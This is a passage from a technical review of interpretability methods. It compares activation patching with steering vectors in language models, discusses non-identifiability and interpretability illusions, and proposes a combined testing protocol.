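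The paper also doesn't specify which positions each patch in the layer scan replaced. If each patch replaced every position, the effect would be the same at all layers, apart from numerical error, so the location of the peak would mean nothing. Separate heatmaps by layer and position show the good-news effect in middle to late layers around the words that describe the outcome, but they cover only one prompt pair per model.

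*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports agreement on a larger scale. Nadaf built steering vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average state on prompts with demonstrations minus the average on prompts without them. He made a separate vector for each of eight wordings of a task, to test whether a vector made with one wording works with another.

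For the patching test, both runs were steered runs. The clean run used the vector made with the matching wording, and the corrupted run used one made with a different wording. Nadaf copied the residual stream between them at each layer and counted correct answers:

| Model | Average best layer for steering | Layers where patching worked well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 11.4 | 12–18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 11.5 | 24–32 |
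| Gemma-2-9B, both versions | 21.3 | 22–36 |
| Mistral-7B, both versions | 13.2 | 14–22 |

Nadaf takes the match as evidence that steering acts at specific bottlenecks in the model's processing, but the design makes a match likely in any model. If the two runs share a prompt, as they appear to, they are identical until the layer where Nadaf adds the vectors. After that, they differ only at the last token. Patching that token at any later layer must then reproduce the clean run's next token, so patching should start to work at the layer where he steered.

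The mismatches are therefore harder to explain than the matches. In the instruction-tuned Llama, patching worked only from layer 24 onwards, far above the average steering layer. In the base Llama, steering gave correct Spanish translations 83.3 per cent of the time, but patching recovered none at any layer. Patching may have failed there because it controlled only the first token, and many translations take several, but Nadaf doesn't test this.

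Patching also succeeded on the tasks that steering handled well, such as plurals and past tenses, and failed on reversing a sentence's sentiment. This pattern is weaker support than it seems, because the score counts correct answers. If the steered clean run usually gets a task wrong, copying its states can't produce many correct answers.

The study's main finding does more to explain the conflict in Qwen and Llama. Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which reads words directly from an internal state. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens didn't reveal the answer at any layer. When the base Llama named capitals, steering at layer 4 was 88.0 per cent accurate, but the right answer was among the lens's top ten words in at most 5.6 per cent of examples at any layer. Steering can therefore work well long before the answer appears in a readable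 form. Patching the last token with its natural state works only once the relevant information has reached that token, so the best layers for the two methods may well differ.

### Whether patching finds good places to steer

Anyone who chooses a steering site from a patch grid assumes that a high restoration score predicts a strong steering effect. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption with attention heads in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They started with pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain time in prose and in verse, and the model's reply to each. They patched one head at a time from the verse run into the prose run, measured how far the log-probability shifted towards the verse reply, and then steered the heads with the largest effects.

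Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this choice of heads with two alternatives, heads whose states let a probe identify the concept most accurately and heads picked at random. The tasks were making the model refuse harmless requests, making it less flattering in its feedback, and making it write verse. Another model judged the replies. The table gives some of the average success rates when they steered by adding a difference of class means:

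| Model and task | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, refusal | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-14B, less flattery | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-14B, verse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-13B, refusal | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

In Qwen-14B, steering heads chosen by patching worked better than steering random heads in all nine combinations of task and steering method. Patching beat probes as a way to choose heads in six combinations, tied in one and lost in two. The larger loss was on verse, where overwriting heads with their scaled average state succeeded 45 per cent of the time with heads chosen by probes and 20 per cent with heads chosen by patching. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe patching as consistently better than probes, which is too strong for these results. Patching's advantage over random selection is much clearer, although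 random heads did slightly better on refusal in OLMo-13B with one trained steering method.

The averages cover ten steering strengths and 12 proportions of heads, from 1 to 100 per cent. At 100 per cent, every selection method steers the same heads, so that part of the average can't distinguish the methods. The average also includes strengths that nobody would choose in practice. It measures how well a set of heads works across many settings, which may differ from how well it works at its best setting.

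Choosing heads by a gradient estimate of the patching effect worked about as well as choosing them by real patches. Heads chosen by the estimate scored 0.41 on refusal in Qwen-14B and 0.80 on flattery, compared with 0.46 and 0.78 for heads chosen by patching. Choosing heads by setting each one to zero usually did worse, perhaps because only a patch isolates the difference between verse and prose that the steering vector also contains. But on verse in Qwen-14B, heads chosen by zeroing scored 0.36 with the difference of class means and beat those chosen by patching.

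These results concern attention heads chosen in groups, so they don't establish that the brightest cell in a residual-stream grid is the best place to steer. An earlier paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023), used the causal tracing method of Meng et al. to find where GPT-J stores facts, then edited the weights of different layers to change those facts. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit, so a layer where restoring information works well can be a poor place to change it. This needn't hold for steering, which changes a state during one run, whereas editing weights changes how a layer responds to many inputs.

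An optimiser can also choose the sites. In *Activation Scaling*, Stoehr and colleagues trained multipliers that strengthen, weaken or reverse existing activations, with a penalty for using many of them. The sites that remain are therefore useful for that intervention. A patch grid requires no training, but it ranks sites by the effect of replacing activations rather than scaling them.

The direct test would be to patch and steer at every cell on the same prompts. Bianco and Shiller patched a residual-stream state at only one site, Shih and colleagues compared the methods at one site per model, and Venkatesh steered only at the peaks. Researchers could steer each prompt with the difference between its own patched and original states, multiplied by 1, 2, 5 and so on. The effect at 1 would equal the patching effect exactly, and larger strengths would show whether dark cells stay dark. Repeating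 this with the average difference from other prompts would show how much of any disagreement between patching and steering comes from averaging.

### Differences between models

Steering results from one model don't reliably carry over to another. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva and colleagues tested steering methods on up to 36 models and found that the reliability of function vectors varied substantially between model families.

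In Nadaf's results, steering accuracy on a single task differed widely between models. When steered to name the category of a word, such as "bird" for "robin", the base Gemma was right 90.2 per cent of the time and the base Llama 8.5 per cent. Steering the models to turn words into capitals worked 41 to 87 per cent of the time in the Llama and Gemma models and at most 9 per cent in Mistral. Much of this variation may reflect what the models can already do. Across the 12 tasks, each model's accuracy without steering or demonstrations correlated with its accuracy under steering at 0.72 to 0.87. A researcher should therefore check how well two models do a task unaided before comparing how well steering works in them.

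Steering can succeed in two models but affect their later layers differently. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering towards the colour of an object raised the share of examples where the logit lens decoded the right word from 1.2 to about 92 per cent. In the base Llama, the lens decoded the right capital in at most 7.8 per cent of examples, even after successful steering. Nadaf suggests that steering vectors in Mistral write information about the answer directly into the residual stream, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process the prompt. Mistral doesn't fit this division neatly, since steering it towards the right capital also left the logit lens output almost unchanged.

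## What a moved margin shows about a representation

Researchers often combine patching and steering results into an argument about what a model represents:

1. Patching the state at a site moves the decision margin.
2. Steering along a vector $v$ at that site also moves it.
3. Therefore $v$ is how the model encodes the relevant variable there.
4. Therefore the model decides by reading $v$.

Step 1 shows that the two prompts' states differ in some way that later layers respond to. Step 2 shows that later layers respond to $v$ at the strength used. Step 3 doesn't follow, because neither step establishes how $v$ relates to the difference between the states. Suppose the gradient of the margin is $g = (1, 0)$, the natural difference is $d = (1, 1)$ and the steering vector is $v = (1, -1)$. To first order, the patch and steering at a strength of 1 each raise the margin by 1. But $d$ and $v$ are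 perpendicular, so the clean and corrupted states have the same component along $v$, and the model can't be using that component to tell the two prompts apart.

Step 4 adds a claim about runs without any intervention. Even if $v$ encodes the variable, the model may store it there without using it, as the toy network that adds three numbers does with its partial sum.

### Many vectors with the same effect

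Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering results can never single out one vector. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the state into a change in the logits. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ has the same first-order effect as steering with $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ works equally well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

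The argument is very strong for a decision margin, because the margin has only one gradient at a given state. If a model's states have 4,096 dimensions, a state can change along 4,095 independent directions without changing the margin to first order. Testing more prompts helps because the gradient varies between prompts, but 200 prompts rule out at most 200 dimensions.

This is less secure for the full set of logits. A vocabulary usually has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so $J$ may have no null space, meaning no $v_0$ that it maps to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from how the states vary over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the states vary appreciably in only about 60 dimensions. But a direction in which states vary little may still affect the logits strongly, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the space of such directions is the same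 as the null space. Also, if they took one state per prompt, the 200 states couldn't vary in more than 199 dimensions in any model.

Their experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and scored the replies with classifiers. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to $v$ changed the scores by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they count as negligible. But if $v$ is much longer than 1, this addition hardly changes its direction. For example, it would turn a vector of length 10 by only about 6 degrees.

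Another test measured the next-token logits directly, using perpendicular vectors as long as $v$. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9, so that vector was clearly not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further, by 57.8, but this change includes the effect of removing $v$. If the random vector moved the logits as far as the perpendicular one did, and its effect were unrelated to that of removing $v$, the total distance would be about 59.9 by Pythagoras' theorem. The measured distance was slightly smaller, so the perpendicular vector was no less disruptive than a random one.

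The experiments therefore show only that quite different changes to the logits can give similar formality scores, which is a weaker result than the proof's. This is still a problem for step 3, the inference of a particular direction from its effect on behaviour.

### Patching along a single direction

One way to tie $v$ to the natural difference is to patch only the part of the state that lies along it. If $\hat{v}$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1, this adds $(\hat{v} \cdot d)\,\hat{v}$ to the corrupted state, and to first order the margin changes by

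$$(\hat{v} \cdot d)\,(g \cdot \hat{v})$$

The patch therefore moves the margin only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and the margin responds to $v$. In the example above, $\hat{v} \cdot d$ is zero, so the patch correctly shows no effect.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows that a direction can vary with the input and affect the output for unrelated reasons. Their toy network takes a number $x$, sets three hidden units to $x$, 0 and $x$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. A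 researcher might conclude that this direction carries the input, although the signal normally travels through the third unit.

The paper reports the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the intended answer. They applied it to the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found did not contribute significantly to the task. Patching along the trained direction removed 46.7 per cent of the margin between the names, but patching all the hidden neurons raised the margin by 8 per cent. If these effects are additive, patching every direction except the trained one would have raised it by about 55 per cent.

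At least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the layer's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. A direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, removing 127.5 per cent of the margin instead of 140.7.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone accepts as the normal route. That unit would fail the check too, because it keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, while the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues get these figures without rescaling the remaining part of each direction to length 1. They expect rescaling to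 weaken the effects further, but it restores both in full, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units. The check doesn't distinguish the normal route from the other one, with or without rescaling.

The toy network is also a poor test because its natural hidden states all have the form $(x, 0, x)$, so patching the third unit alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Wu and colleagues argue that such overlap with ignored directions is an ordinary feature of the geometry of representations, since a network's hidden states can also vary in directions that later weights don't use.

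They also point out that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 85 per cent in their own study of how Alpaca solves a reasoning task. They call this a failure to find any relevant structure. That is a fair objection to the claim that the direction controls the decision, but the four-step argument requires only that the margin move, and 46.7 per cent is a large movement. The comparison with the whole layer is better evidence than the toy network, because it shows that copying the layer's complete state doesn't move the margin towards the other name. The layer might still hold the information in two directions that cancel each other out, which the 2023 paper describes as possible but implausible as a general explanation.

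### States outside the model's normal range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions produce states unlike natural ones. They call the difference harmless when it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates a path that natural inputs leave inactive.

Their worked example has three hidden units and two natural states for each of two classes, A and B. Each class-A state activates either the first or the second unit, and the class-B states activate none. Adding the difference of class means to a class-B state makes the network classify it as A. For one class-B state, this happens because the vector activates the third unit, which is inactive in all four natural states. For the other, the vector activates the first unit, as a genuine class-A state does. The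 vector is added at a strength of 1, so keeping a vector at its natural size doesn't guarantee that it works through the model's usual computation. The same vector can also work through the usual computation on one prompt and through a normally inactive path on another.

It is hard to measure how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows in advance which paths a model normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by planting hidden paths in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted path added activity in a later MLP only if an intervention pushed that MLP's input beyond anything in the test prompts. The models' tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are". Liu and Chen then switched the planted paths off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

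On the pronoun task, measuring an edited state's distance to the nearest natural state was a poor safeguard. It scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying successes that used a planted path, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the edited states behind those successes were usually closer to natural states than the ones behind genuine successes.

Liu and Chen did much better by looking at later layers. They restricted each MLP neuron after the site to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted path pushed individual neurons out of range. When the path only produced unusual combinations of normal values, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

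The results partly support both sides of the dispute. When the more visible kinds of planted path were present, distributed alignment search used them in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task, so an optimiser will readily use such a path. In the unmodified models, however, at most 0.8 per cent of successes with standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, and none did when the intervention replaced the whole state. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of successes depended on out-of-range activity when Liu and Chen searched for directions outside the main one on the "is" or "are" task.

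This is reassuring for whole-state patches, but the unmodified models could contain paths that use unusual combinations of normal values, and the measure caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted ones. Also, the mean-difference vectors in these tests were at most five times their natural length, so the results provide little evidence about function vectors 26 or 77 times as long as the natural difference.

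### Writing a state that the model uses

Shih and colleagues, who found that function vectors could change an answer without recreating the model's natural state, also report an edit that passes a much stricter test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves in a small puzzle and write down the puzzle's state after each one. The state has two visible bits and one hidden bit, and each move flips one of the visible bits. Reversing the order of two moves that flip different visible bits leads to the same visible bits but the opposite hidden bit. They used two versions of the puzzle, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, which have different rules for updating the hidden bit.

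They made the edit after the model had written the current hidden bit. They used separate examples to calculate the model's average internal state at that token for each of the eight puzzle states. To change the hidden bit from 0 to 1, they added the difference between the two relevant averages at layer 12, keeping only the part inside a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream (a rank-16 edit). They left the prompt text unchanged, so it still showed the old bit.

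If the edit writes a new hidden bit, the model should apply the next move to the edited puzzle state. It did so in 80 per cent of cases for Q8 and 91 per cent for D8. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the chosen subspace, produced that result about 2 per cent of the time.

This isn't conclusive on its own. In both groups, flipping the current hidden bit flips the next one whatever the move, so the edit might simply push the model towards a particular answer. The move-swap control tests this by keeping the edited state and changing the next move. If the correct next bit is 0 after one move and 1 after another, an edit that only favoured 0 would give 0 both times. The model's answers instead matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

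The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the model's internal state may already contain the next answer along with the current hidden bit. The conflicting-continuation control tests for this by copying in a state from another prompt that had the desired puzzle state but a different next answer. In Q8, the model followed the current prompt's move 80 per cent of the time and the copied answer 20 per cent. In D8, the figures were 90 and 10 per cent.

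Later layers therefore combine the edited bit with the next move. Because the hidden bit has only two values, an edit that reversed the model's next answer, whatever it was, could also pass these tests. Testing a variable with more values would distinguish the two explanations. Still, a reversal signal would have to interact with the move in later layers, which is close to using the bit.

The hidden bit could be decoded perfectly at the edited token in every version of the model, because the token itself states its value. But the edit had no reliable effect in the original model or in a version fine-tuned only on final answers, so training on the written states apparently made the model use the bit at that token. The main result held in Mistral-7B after the same training, with 93 and 94 per cent agreement. However, both models learned a small artificial task and may not resemble models never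 trained to write out such states.

Shih and colleagues also made a function vector for the Q8 model. It produced the intended next state on 64.3 per cent of new examples, not far below the edit's 80 per cent, yet only 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Two quite different changes can therefore produce similar behaviour, which is a practical case of non-identifiability. The function vector might still change the hidden bit indirectly if later layers convert it, and the move-swap control would be a good test of this.

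These studies suggest three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes the answer | The preferred answer changes on new prompts |
| The effect depends on the direction | Other vectors of the same length have much less effect |
| The intervention writes a state that the model uses | The result changes correctly when the next operation changes |

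The function vector in Qwen supports the first claim, the one in Llama supports the first and second, and the hidden-bit edit supports the third. The landmark prompts allow a similar test. If a change at "Colosseum" makes the model treat it as the Eiffel Tower, the answer should become "Paris" when the prompt asks for a city and "France" when it asks for a country. A vector that only makes "Paris" more likely would not change the second answer to "France".

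### Testing patching and steering together

A fair comparison uses the same site, prompts and margin for both methods:

1. Construct $v$ from one set of prompt pairs and use new pairs for the remaining steps.
2. Patch the whole clean state into the corrupted run.
3. Patch only the component along $v$, and then everything except that component.
4. Steer along $v$ at its natural size, then at larger multiples such as 2, 5 and 10.
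5. Repeat the steering with other vectors of the same length, including random ones and ones built from unrelated contrasts.

The two partial patches in step 3 are

$$h_{\text{corrupted}} + (\hat{v} \cdot d)\,\hat{v} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{\text{corrupted}} + d - (\hat{v} \cdot d)\,\hat{v}$$

The natural size in step 4 is the average of $\hat{v} \cdot d$, the difference between the two states along $v$. It can be much smaller than the length of $d$. If $d$ has length 3.0 but its component along $v$ is only 0.5, steering by 3.0 goes six times too far. For a single pair, steering by $\hat{v} \cdot d$ is the same operation as patching along $v$, so comparing the two results is a useful check on the code.

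The restoration scores from steps 2 and 3 can then separate several explanations:

| Whole state | Only along $v$ | Everything except $v$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | $v$ carries most of the difference that later layers use |
| High | Low | High | The model uses other directions |
| High | High | High | The information extends beyond $v$ or has copies |
| High | Low | Low | Later layers need both parts together |
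| Low | High | Low or negative | The rest of the state cancels the effect of $v$, or $v$ activates an unusual path |
| Low | Low | Low | A patch at this site alone transfers little of the difference |

The perpendicular vectors at the start of this section belong in the second row. For them, steering along $v$ works, but patching along it does nothing, and patching the rest of the state produces the whole effect. A result in this row can also mean that $v$ is slightly wrong. In D8, a one-dimensional edit failed because it used the direction with the most variation, but adding a second direction restored the full effect. The MLP direction in GPT-2 belongs in the fifth row.

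A high score for everything except $v$ does not by itself indicate a hidden path. In the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the main causal direction and the direction of greatest variation, then trained a new direction in the remaining space. The new direction succeeded in 24 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and none of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The information probably just occupied more than one direction.

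Steering helps interpret the last row. If $v$ moves the margin only at many times its natural size, later layers can respond to $v$, and the researcher should repeat the patches at later layers and other positions. If unrelated vectors of the same length do the same, the site is sensitive to large changes in general. An effect that disappears on the new pairs suggests that $v$ captured details of the original prompts.

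Even the first row doesn't prove step 3, because in the toy network, the direction that combines the first two units would give the ideal scores of 1, 1 and 0. Researchers should therefore also check whether neurons in later layers leave their normal range, and whether the answer changes correctly when the question does. A vector that passes both checks is a good candidate for how the model encodes the variable at that site. Testing step 4 also requires noising along $v$. If that removes most of the gap, the model relied on that component for its decision on those prompts.
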